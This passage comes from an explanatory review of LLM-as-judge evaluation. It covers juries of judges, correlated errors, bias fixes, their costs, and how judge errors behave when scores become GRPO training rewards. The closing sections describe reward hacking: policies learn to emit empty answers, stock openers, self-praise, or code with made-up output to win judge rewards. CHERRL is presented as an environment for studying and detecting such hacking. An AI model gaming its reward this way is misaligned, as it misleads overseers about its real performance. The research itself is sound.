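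More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the jury's score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and changed nothing on the other datasets. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI but lost 1.3 on MNLI. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the jury's score and the score expected if the judges voted independently. A third method, which gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the jury worse on AlphaNLI.

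### Why both results can be true

Verga and colleagues' jury beat each of its members in three of the four columns, so Kohli's explanation that they compared it with the average judge isn't quite right. But the margins over the best member were small, as one would expect from a jury worth fewer than two independent votes. The larger margins were over GPT-4, which wasn't on the jury.

The members' relative strength matters too. Verga and colleagues' three judges were about equally good, so each could correct some of the others' mistakes. On SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 6.5 points better than the whole jury, and the weaker judges often outvoted it. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the jury more accurate on MNLI.

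A developer often doesn't know in advance which judge will be best for a task. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench. Finding the best judge requires human labels from the task itself, and detecting small differences requires many. Suppose two judges label 200 items, and on a fifth of them exactly one judge is right. The measured difference in accuracy then has a margin of error of about 6 points. That is precise enough to identify a clear leader, such as Claude on SNLI, but not to separate judges that differ by a point or two. If a developer can't tell which judge is best, a jury is a reasonable way to avoid picking a bad one.

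### A jury that beat every member

A jury can beat its best member even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) used models to check whether a product description supports a stated attribute, such as the color silver. Seven models, each with three prompts, made 21 judges, which labeled 12,726 products for $290.50. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6, effective votes. The majority vote was still right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average judge.

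However, the reference labels favor the jury. Each product came with a label from the program that generated it, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without review if a majority of the jury agreed with it. An expert settled only the other 11% of cases. From an audit of 400 accepted labels, the team estimated that about 2.1% of all products had a wrong label that was accepted. The jury was scored as correct on all of these, so correcting the labels would lower its accuracy to about 93.1%. If the best single judge was right on half of them, its accuracy would stay at 92.1%, and the jury's lead would shrink from three percentage points to one.

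Two hypothetical juries of nine judges show why the effective number of votes doesn't determine a jury's accuracy. Every judge in both juries is right about 83% of the time.

- In the first jury, all nine judges fail on the same 8% of items, and each also fails independently on a tenth of the rest. The correlation is 0.42, which gives 2.1 effective votes. The majority corrects almost all the independent mistakes and is right 92% of the time.
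- In the second jury, five judges are exact copies of one another and the other four are independent. The average correlation is only 0.28, which gives 2.8 effective votes. But the five copies always form the majority, so the jury is right 83% of the time.

SynthAVE's judges may be more like the first jury, making many separate mistakes that the vote can correct. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) also distinguish errors shared by a whole jury from errors concentrated in a subgroup, and they warn against using the effective number to predict majority-vote accuracy.

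### Choosing the members

Using different models helps more than using different prompts. In SynthAVE, three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Nine judges from three families averaged 93.7%, so most of the benefit came with far fewer than 21 judges.

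However, choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independence. The most correlated pair in Kohli's jury was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

Newer and stronger judges seem to share even more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, about the same as the best single judge. Mistakes in the benchmark could account for some of the correlation, because accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label.

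Adding weaker judges can make a jury more diverse without making it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small open-weight ones, which raised the effective number of votes to 3.83. On RewardBench, this mixed jury was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three frontier judges. On a set of safety comparisons where the frontier judges had little advantage, the mixed jury scored 71.3% and the frontier judges 68.0%.

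Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended Kohli's test to 32 judges and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. They then looked for better juries of five and seven by starting with the most accurate judges and replacing one or two with models whose errors overlapped less with the rest. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, even though the new members ranked 15th or lower on their own. The gain would probably be smaller on new items, because Li and colleagues chose and scored the juries on the same items.

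Other recent comparisons also found that juries had little advantage over a good single judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models, the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median score of several rubric judges, and none of their juries clearly beat the best single judge on any dataset.

### How much agreement is worth

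A unanimous verdict is more reliable than a split one, but less reliable than it would be if the judges made mistakes independently. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. With independent judges, that figure would have been about 0.02%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. In the SynthAVE audit, the expert found no mistakes in 100 unanimous verdicts, so a developer needs to check how reliable unanimous verdicts are on their own task. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a second stage that compares claims the jury has accepted with evidence when the judges' mistakes are likely to overlap.

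Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look statistically significant when it isn't. Ten judges voting on 100 items produce 1,000 votes, but those votes aren't independent. Hossain and colleagues ran two tests on many samples of 100 pairs, one treating every vote as independent and the other treating each pair as a single observation. In 28% of the samples from one RewardBench category, the first test found a significant difference and the second did not. An evaluator should therefore combine the votes on each item before calculating the margin of error.

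### Taking turns at the price of one judge

A full jury of five needs five calls for every answer. *CyclicJudge* has the judges take turns, so each answer needs only one. Suppose that, of three judges, a lenient one adds a point to every score, a strict one subtracts a point and the third does neither. If the lenient judge scores all 300 of a model's answers, the average is a point too high. If each judge scores 100, the offsets cancel. The evaluator shuffles the questions first so that no judge gets all the questions on one topic.

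The benefit follows from the variance of a model's average score:

Q/n + A/(n × m) + N/(n × m × k) + (J/k) × (K − k)/(K − 1)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number of answers the model writes to each, and k is the number of judges used out of K available. Q is the variation between questions, A is the variation between a model's answers to the same question, and N is the remaining noise. J is the variance of the judges' average offsets. The last term equals J with one judge and zero with all K judges.

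The formula assumes that the same k judges score every answer. Having the judges take turns also removes the last term, but doesn't require every judge to score each answer. The table compares four ways of allocating B judge calls per question on MT-Bench. The five judges were also the models being ranked. The last column shows how often the top-ranked model differed from the full jury's choice when B was 5.

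| Who scores the answers | Variance in addition to Q/n | Top-rank flips |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | J + (A + N)/(n × B) | 0.513 |
| A randomly chosen judge scores each answer | (A + J + N)/(n × B) | 0.328 |
| All five judges score each answer | (5A + N)/(n × B) | 0.272 |
| The judges take turns | (A + N)/(n × B) | 0.200 |

With 50 calls per question, having judges take turns almost always found the jury's top model, while a single judge missed it about half the time. On a mental-health benchmark, all three ways of using several judges found the top model every time with just five calls, so taking turns had no advantage.

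Turn-taking is useful for ranking models, but each answer's score still includes one judge's full offset. This matters if the developer wants to pick the best of several answers. Success is also measured by agreement with the full jury, which can be wrong.

### Biases the whole jury shares

If three judges add 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 points to any answer with markdown, averaging their scores adds 1.0 point. Having the judges take turns also adds 1.0 on average. A jury evens out the differences between judges but keeps the bias they share. All five judges in Soumik's formatting test preferred markdown, so a jury of those five would prefer it too. Juries work better against self-preference because different judges favor different models. If only one of three judges adds 1.5 points to its own family's answers, the jury's average adds 0.5 to those answers.

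One faulty judge can move an average a long way. If two judges give an answer 8 and a third gives everything 1, the average is 5.7 but the median is still 8. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) analyzes such failures and proposes a more robust way to combine scores. A median doesn't help when most judges have the same bias.

Consensus alignment adjusts each judge to agree more with the others. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Elo ratings, which rise or fall after each comparison, as in chess. A small neural network sets how much each comparison changes the ratings and softens the judge's win-or-lose verdict. It uses measures of how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer, which can reveal self-preference. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges and needs no human labels.

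On 100 new prompts, the spread between judges' ratings fell by 63.4%, and their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. But averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89. A developer who can run all ten judges would do better to average their ratings, so the method is mainly useful for correcting judges used alone.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of their method that didn't see the judge's own answer. The judges then agreed with one another even more, but their ratings' correlation with people's fell to 0.510, lower than before any correction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges prefer long answers, the method could strengthen that preference.

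### Letting the judges debate

Letting judges discuss an item before they decide has tended to make their verdicts worse. In *SLMJury*, the best debate was 0.77 points less accurate than the same model judging alone, and the best debate between different models was 3.29 points less accurate than its strongest participant. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that bias rose sharply after the first round of debate and that further rounds didn't bring it back down. One likely reason is that a judge who reads a persuasive but mistaken argument may adopt the mistake, which a jury avoids when its members vote separately.

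## Which fix works on which bias, and what does it cost?

Order swapping deals with position bias, and a correct reference answer deals with many factual errors, but neither reliably removes length or style bias. Corrections learned from human labels can reduce length bias, and removing markdown from the answers eliminates a preference for it. Most fixes add judge calls, so their cost depends on the number of extra calls and the price of each.

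### Several fixes on the same comparisons

Most experiments test one or two fixes, and each experiment uses its own judges and data. Soumik tried nine set-ups with five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The set-ups were a plain prompt, order swapping, three votes from one model, a jury from several model families, a five-criterion rubric, step-by-step reasoning, a reference answer and two combinations. In the cheaper combination, the judge reasons through the rubric once in each order. The statistical comparison covers this combination, its three parts and the plain prompt.

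The judges worked through 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, 200 adversarial items from LLMBar and 375 pairs written to isolate particular biases. In most of the 375 pairs, an unbiased judge should declare a tie:

- Position pairs show the same answer twice.
- Length pairs show an answer and a padded version of it.
- Style pairs show the same content in markdown and in plain prose, in both orders.
- Origin pairs show answers that two different models wrote to the same question.

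The bias score is the share of verdicts for one version minus the share for the other. With the plain prompt, position bias was at most 0.04, while style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 and length bias from −0.12 to +0.44. The length scores are less certain because all five judges seemed to prefer the shorter answer in the first version of the study.

Style bias also depended on the topic. Averaged over the five judges, the preference for markdown was 0.76 on factual questions and 0.71 on mathematics, but only 0.06 on creative writing. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, in which case some of the preference is justified.

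### Why position bias looked so small

Position pairs show a judge the same answer twice, so it can call a tie. They don't show what happens when it has to choose between two different answers of similar quality. On real MT-Bench pairs, Norman and colleagues measured position bias of 0.002 to 0.125 for the same five judges. Their scale also gives a smaller number for the same preference. If there are no ties, choosing the first position 62.5% of the time scores 0.125 on their scale and 0.25 on Soumik's.

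Order still mattered in Soumik's own MT-Bench results. Swapping raised the share of ties by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the judge. Some of the disagreements between the two orders are probably noise, but there shouldn't be much noise at a temperature of 0.1.

### What the fixes did to agreement

The table shows kappa with the human labels on MT-Bench, which include ties.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reasoning | Swapping | All three |
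|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.445 | 0.380 | 0.522 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.416 | 0.451 | 0.449 | 0.502 | 0.549 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.440 | 0.480 | 0.457 | 0.503 | 0.529 |
| GPT-4o | 0.440 | 0.427 | 0.456 | 0.485 | 0.473 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.455 | 0.457 | 0.459 | 0.480 | 0.463 |

The combination raised raw agreement by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Flash, 4.5 for Llama and less than one for GPT-4o. Swapping alone did better than the combination for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

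Only the combination's gains for Claude and Flash remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There are 20 comparisons with the plain prompt (five judges and four fixes), so without the correction a few would look significant by chance. Soumik used McNemar's test, which compares how many items only one set-up gets right with how many only the other gets right. For Claude, only the combination was right on 69 items, and only the plain prompt was right on 23.

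Claude's 7-point gain from reasoning alone has a p-value of 0.004, just above the significance threshold of about 0.003. In a regression that Soumik ran on the same data, the gain passes with a p-value of 0.0009. The revised paper also keeps an older paragraph that corrects for only seven tests and counts this gain as significant. Llama's gain from the combination misses the threshold in both analyses.

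Much of the benefit of swapping seems to come from ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons ties, while every judge except Claude did so only 3% or 4% of the time with the plain prompt. Swapping raised those judges' rate to between 13% and 21%, and some of the new ties matched the human ones. Claude already called 24% ties with the plain prompt, but reasoning cut that to 4% and raised its agreement, so it had apparently often called ties on the wrong comparisons.

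On LLMBar, where every item has a clear winner, swapping lowered the accuracy of all five judges by 2.5 to 7 points in the study's first version, because ties counted as wrong. If a judge's verdict depends on the order for 10 of 100 items, it gets about 5 of them right in any one order. Swapping turns all 10 into ties, so the judge loses about 5 points. If each tie counted as half right, its score would stay about the same. This is another reason to average the two orders when every pair needs a winner.

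Reasoning helped all five judges on LLMBar, by 1.5 to 13 points. The combination, which includes swapping, lowered accuracy for every judge but Claude.

### Higher agreement, but not less length bias

The combination raised agreement but didn't make judges more neutral about length. GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to +0.28, Llama's from +0.44 to +0.56 and Flash's from +0.24 to +0.36. Claude went from slightly preferring short answers to slightly preferring long ones. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell, from +0.40 to +0.32. Each score is based on 50 pairs, so a change of 0.10 is a net shift of five verdicts, but four of the five judges moved towards longer answers. The rubric may have contributed, since one of its criteria is completeness.

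Some evidence suggests that the combination reduces style bias. In the first version of the study, it cut the average style score from 0.84 to 0.58, and reasoning alone cut it by 0.14. But the markdown answer always came first in those pairs, and the revision, which averages over both orders, has much lower baselines.

*CARE* (2026), a method for combining judges, is based on the concern that judges' biases can compound in a jury in ways that fixes for a single judge don't address.

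### Which fix works on which bias

The next table summarizes the evidence on each fix. M means an experiment measured the effect, and I means the effect is inferred from how the fix works or from indirect evidence. "Untested" means there is no direct test and no good basis for a prediction.

| Fix | Noise | Position | Length | Style | Self-preference | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
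| Repeated sampling | Reduces (M) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | Consistent errors remain (M) |
| Order swapping | Reduces a little (I) | Balances (M) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) |
| Expected score | Reduces (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | Untested |
| Calibration within groups | No effect (I) | Reduces (M) | Reduces (M) | Untested | Reduces (M) | Untested |
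| Warning in the prompt | Untested | Little effect (M) | Little effect (M) | Little effect (M) | Untested | Helps with invented citations (M) |
| Self-review for a named bias | Untested | Mixed (M) | Reduces (M) | Reduces a little (M) | Untested | Helps with invented citations (M) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Untested | Untested | No reduction (M) | Weak sign of a reduction (M) | Untested | Reduces in mathematics and code (M) |
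| Reference answer | Untested | Untested | Probably reduces (I) | Probably reduces (I) | Depends on who wrote it (M) | Reduces if correct (M) |
| Rubric | Untested | Order of criteria matters (M) | Can favor long answers (I) | Untested | Untested | Reduces for listed errors (M) |
| Jury | Reduces (I) | Evens out differences (I) | Shared bias remains (I) | Shared bias remains (I) | Reduces (M) | Reduces partly (M) |
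| Stripping markdown | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | Removes this preference (I) | Untested | No effect (I) |

The entry for reasoning and factual error draws partly on *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested small Qwen3 judges with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding, where the judge has to check steps. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy, in some cases because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

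Self-review has a mixed entry for position because Yin and colleagues found that it made two of their judges more consistent when the answers swapped places, but slightly lowered gpt-oss-120b's consistency, from 80.0% to 78.2%.

A developer can fill an untested cell by running the judge several times on pairs whose correct ranking is known, with and without the fix, and comparing the squared bias. With few runs, squaring the observed misranking rate p overestimates the squared bias on average. If a judge misranks a pair in one of five runs, squaring 0.2 gives 0.04, even though the one error could easily be noise. Buvanesh and colleagues correct for this by subtracting p(1 − p)/(R − 1), where R is the number of runs. In this example, the correction is 0.16/4 = 0.04, which leaves an estimate of zero.

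### What each fix costs

The cost of one call is

c = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

A pairwise comparison with 400 tokens of instructions, a 100-token question and two 500-token answers uses 1,500 input tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so 1,000 such comparisons cost $3 for input and, if the judge writes 300 tokens each time, another $3 for output.

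In the table, r is the cost of reading a reference and g is the cost of writing one. The reference has 500 tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2 writes it at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The rubric has five criteria of 50 tokens each, and the judge writes 50 tokens about each criterion.

| Set-up | Cost per comparison | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One call | c | $6.00 |
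| Both orders | 2c | $12.00 |
| k repeats in one order, k = 5 | kc | $30.00 |
| Jury of three, one order | c₁ + c₂ + c₃ | $18.00 |
| New reference for every comparison | c + r + g | $27.80 |
| One reference per ten comparisons | c + r + g/10 | $9.08 |
| Whole rubric, one call per answer | 2 × cost of a rubric call | $10.00 |
| n criteria in separate calls, n = 5 | 2n × cost of a criterion call | $26.00 |

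The jury figure assumes that all three models cost the same as Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at the same rates. If the judges take turns, each comparison needs only one call. Costs multiply when fixes are combined, so running a jury of three in both orders costs $36.

Expected scores and warnings cost barely more than a single call. Self-review takes about three calls, and early stopping uses more than two only when the two orders give different verdicts.

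References are cheap when many answers share a question, because each question needs only one. A reference costs more when the model has to reason at length to solve the problem, and so does a judge's verdict, because providers charge for reasoning tokens as output. If Sonnet 5.5 reasoned for 2,000 tokens before each verdict, the single-call set-up would cost $26 instead of $6.

Discounts can change these comparisons. Anthropic halves the price of batch jobs that can wait, and cached input for Sonnet 5.5 costs 5% of the normal input price. Scoring each criterion in a separate call sends the same question and answer five times, so caching could cut the cost from $26 to about $12, if the service can cache prompts this short.

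Human labels usually cost more than any of this. CaLLM's roughly 2,400 labels for RewardBench would cost about $900 at the rate in the 2023 study by Wang, Li and colleagues ($30 for 80 questions). A developer can spread that cost over many evaluations for as long as the correction remains valid.

### A fix or a stronger judge?

With the same prompts, 1,000 single calls would cost $0.30 with Claude Haiku 5.5, $12 with Opus 5.5, $24 with Fable 5.2 and $30 with GPT-6 Astra. So $12 pays for judging 1,000 pairs in both orders with Sonnet 5.5 or in one order with Opus 5.5.

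On preference data like MT-Bench, adding a fix can be a better use of money than switching to a more expensive judge. In Soumik's tests, Flash with the combined fix agreed with people 71.0% of the time at about $0.001 per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same fix at about $0.015, and only 58.0% without it. Norman and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at five times the price of Claude Haiku 4.5 per input token, but its kappa on MT-Bench was only 0.489, compared with Haiku's 0.435.

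A stronger judge helps more when answers are objectively right or wrong. On JudgeBench, the same two models had kappas of 0.875 and 0.653. Swapping and repetition don't give a judge knowledge it lacks, so on such tasks the realistic alternative to a stronger judge is a reference answer. Price is a poor guide to strength. The open-weight GPT-oss 120B, at $0.15 per million input tokens, had a kappa of 0.687 on JudgeBench, while the older GPT-4o, at $2.50, had 0.309.

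For some biases, a small judge with a fix performs nearly as well as a large one without it. In Yin and colleagues' tests, Gemma 4 26B with self-review scored 87.8% on position bias, about the same as an unaided Claude Opus 4.6 at 87.4%, and came close to it on length bias. But self-review improved Claude too, so Claude was ahead again when both judges used it.

To rank systems over many comparisons, it may be best to spend the budget on the stronger judge and show it each pair once, in a random order. If individual verdicts matter, judging each pair in both orders is worth the extra cost.

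### Spending only where it matters

A developer can also save the strong judge for hard cases. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 judge each case separately, and GPT-6 Astra settles the cases on which they disagree. If cheap judging costs a per comparison, strong judging costs s, and a share d of comparisons goes to the strong judge, the cost is

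a + d × s

Suppose Haiku 5.5 judges all 1,000 pairs in both orders for $0.60, and its verdict changes with the order on 200 of them. Sending those 200 to Fable 5.2 in both orders costs another $9.60, for a total of $10.20, compared with $48 for using Fable on all 1,000. However, pairs on which Haiku gives the same wrong verdict in both orders are never sent to Fable, so those errors remain.

RACER, the method in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, learns from labeled examples when to switch reasoning on, subject to a limit on average cost. Because future questions may differ from the examples, it trains for the worst mix of questions within a set distance of the training data. It handled unfamiliar questions better than the routing methods Zhang and colleagues compared it with.

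Rerunning a judge that is already stable is rarely worth the money. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, judges' accuracy scores differed by at most 0.6% over three runs, so the researchers ran each judge once. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), new answers from the tested models added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as rerunning a three-judge jury, so the researchers spent their budget on more answers.

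A few human labels can also help more than a larger jury. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a research center at the National University of Singapore, describes a correction that estimates how often each judge wrongly passes or fails an output. With five human-labeled datasets for calibration, the correction's largest error was 1.2%, about half that of the best 14-model jury. When labels aren't available, the same researchers recommend treating an output as suspect if even a few judges flag it, which worked much better than a majority vote in their tests. That rule suits judges that tend to pass too much, but with strict judges it would reject many good answers.

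## What happens to each fix when the judge's score becomes a training reward?

Fixes that only shift or rescale a judge's scores have no effect in GRPO training, because GRPO already normalizes the scores. Fixes that reduce noise speed up learning. Neither kind stops the policy from learning to exploit a judge's bias toward certain answers, such as padded ones.

### From grading answers to shaping them

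When a judge's scores serve as a training reward, they shape the answers it grades later, which doesn't happen in an ordinary evaluation. Whatever the judge overrates becomes more common, so a scoring error too rare to matter in an evaluation can come to affect most answers during training.

For example, some judges accept a mathematics answer that contains only "Thought process:". In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) searched 174,760 answers from a small Qwen model for 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answers like this, and found 19 instances. That many would barely affect an evaluation. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, describes a training run in which 94% of the policy's answers ended up as just those two words.

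### Which errors cancel and which don't

GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which compares an answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt. Two are padded and have a quality of 0.5, and the other two have a quality of 0.6.

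| What the judge adds | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 0.2 to every answer | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.05 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 0.2 to the padded answers | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.05 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

A constant offset raises the mean as much as it raises each reward, so it cancels. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also changes nothing, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. *SetGRPO* (2026) checks both properties on fixed groups of answers. The bonus for padding doesn't cancel, and here it reverses the ranking.

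If all four answers have a quality of 0.6 and the judge adds only 0.01 to the padded ones, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.005 and the advantages are again +1 and −1. When the answers in a group are about equally good, even a tiny bias can determine which ones the policy learns from.

When a reward sums several scores, offsets still cancel, but a score with a wider spread counts for more, as it does in an average of different judges' scores. *MO-GRPO* (2025) avoids this by normalizing each score within the group before summing.

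### Random errors slow learning

Suppose a judge passes 80% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, and its mistakes are random. The average reward is 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.1 for an incorrect one. The difference, 0.7, is Youden's J, the same quantity that appears in the Rogan-Gladen correction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the average gap in advantage between correct and incorrect answers:

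advantage gap = J / standard deviation of the rewards

If half the answers are correct, the gap is 0.7 / 0.497, or about 1.4, compared with 2 for a perfect judge. The policy still learns in the right direction, but from a weaker signal. At J = 0 the judge provides no signal, and below 0 it trains the policy toward wrong answers.

Noise can also lower the final accuracy. Many training set-ups penalize the policy for moving too far from the original model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with this penalty, noisy rewards make the policy settle at a lower accuracy, however long training lasts.

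In experiments, some models tolerated wrong rewards better than others. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, researchers used a related algorithm and flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% without the flips. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they flipped 30%.

### Errors the policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that depend on the answer. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, scored by an exact checker with deliberate errors added. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a common format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

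Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to start with that word, though its working stayed mostly correct. Once nearly every answer earned the reward, the policy had little left to learn from, and accuracy levelled off. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the policy wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the exact checker.

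The outcome depended on how common the trigger was at the start and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, one version of the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one on either side, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

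### What this means for each fix

**Centering a lenient judge's scores** has no effect if the same judge scores the whole group, since GRPO subtracts the group mean anyway. If a lenient judge scores half the answers and a strict one scores the rest, the answers scored by the lenient judge get inflated advantages. A lenient judge can also reach the top of its scale. If it gives every answer 10 out of 10, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

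**Expected scores** can break such ties. But if the answers in a group are equally good and their expected scores differ slightly only because of markdown, normalization turns that difference into full-sized advantages.

**Order swapping** still balances position bias when the reward comes from pairwise verdicts. One simple reward, used as a baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), is each answer's share of wins against the rest of its group. Judging all 28 pairs in a group of 8 in both orders takes 56 calls, compared with 8 for pointwise scores. If the developer instead judges each pair once in a random order, position bias acts mostly as noise, because the policy can't control where its answer appears. But that noise can be large. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which uses random orders in training, reports that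 changing the order moved one reward model's benchmark score by 46.2 points.

Order swapping doesn't remove length bias from the reward, just as it doesn't in evaluation. The method in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) judges every pair in both orders and excludes tied answers from training, but it still needs a separate length adjustment for the winners.

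**Averaging repeats** makes it less likely that noise turns a good answer's advantage negative. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes this case. If each score has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise left after subtracting the mean of a group of G answers has standard deviation

σ × √(1 − 1/G)

Suppose an answer is truly 1 point better than the average of its group of 8, and σ is also 1 point. With one score per answer, its advantage has the wrong sign about 14% of the time. Averaging four scores lowers that to under 2%. Answers closer to the group average get the wrong sign more often. Repeated scoring also multiplies the number of judge calls, which is already 76,800 for a run like those of Lyu and colleagues, with 300 steps of 256 answers. If the judge scores padded answers higher, averaging makes the reward for padding more consistent.

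**Aggregate corrections** have no effect if a developer applies them to the rewards before GRPO normalizes them. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the Rogan-Gladen formula changes every pass from 1 to 1.17 and every fail from 0 to −0.5. Normalization removes this shift and rescaling, so the advantages stay the same. Gupta and Joshi note that methods which correct GRPO for known error rates therefore apply the correction after normalization. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code this way. Their method assumes random mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi found no test of such corrections against errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

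**Calibration fitted on earlier answers** can still affect the reward after normalization if its correction varies between answers, as in multicalibration. But the policy's answers change during training, so the correction may no longer fit them. Suppose a judge overrates padded answers of more than 500 words by 0.2, and the correction subtracts 0.2 from every answer of that length. The policy could avoid the correction by padding its answers to only 490 words, or it could learn to write long answers that deserve their scores and still lose 0.2.

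The judge's error rates may shift too. In one surveyed study, which didn't involve training, the share of wrong answers that a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the judge's errors on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. A developer who relies on calibration would probably need to refit it more often than that.

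### CHERRL: adding a known bias to a clean judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell whether a rising score reflects better answers or a bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to separate the two. One judge scores the answer with a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge looks for one particular feature, and the policy receives

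reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The policy sees only the total, while the researchers track both parts.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The four rewarded features were particular words, a warm tone, a fixed format and self-praise. They tested each feature on both datasets, and the policy hacked the reward in six of the eight settings. It did not exploit the warm tone on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, perhaps because those features were too rare there for it to discover.

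The table shows the six settings where hacking occurred. Onset is the training step at which the bonus had clearly inflated the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. An odds ratio above 1 means that good answers in the first 60 steps were more likely than bad ones to have the feature, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely. The last column gives the trained model's score on IFBench for VerInstruct and on HealthBench for the health questions.

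| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

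Training without the bonus raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Four of the six hacked models scored below the untrained model.

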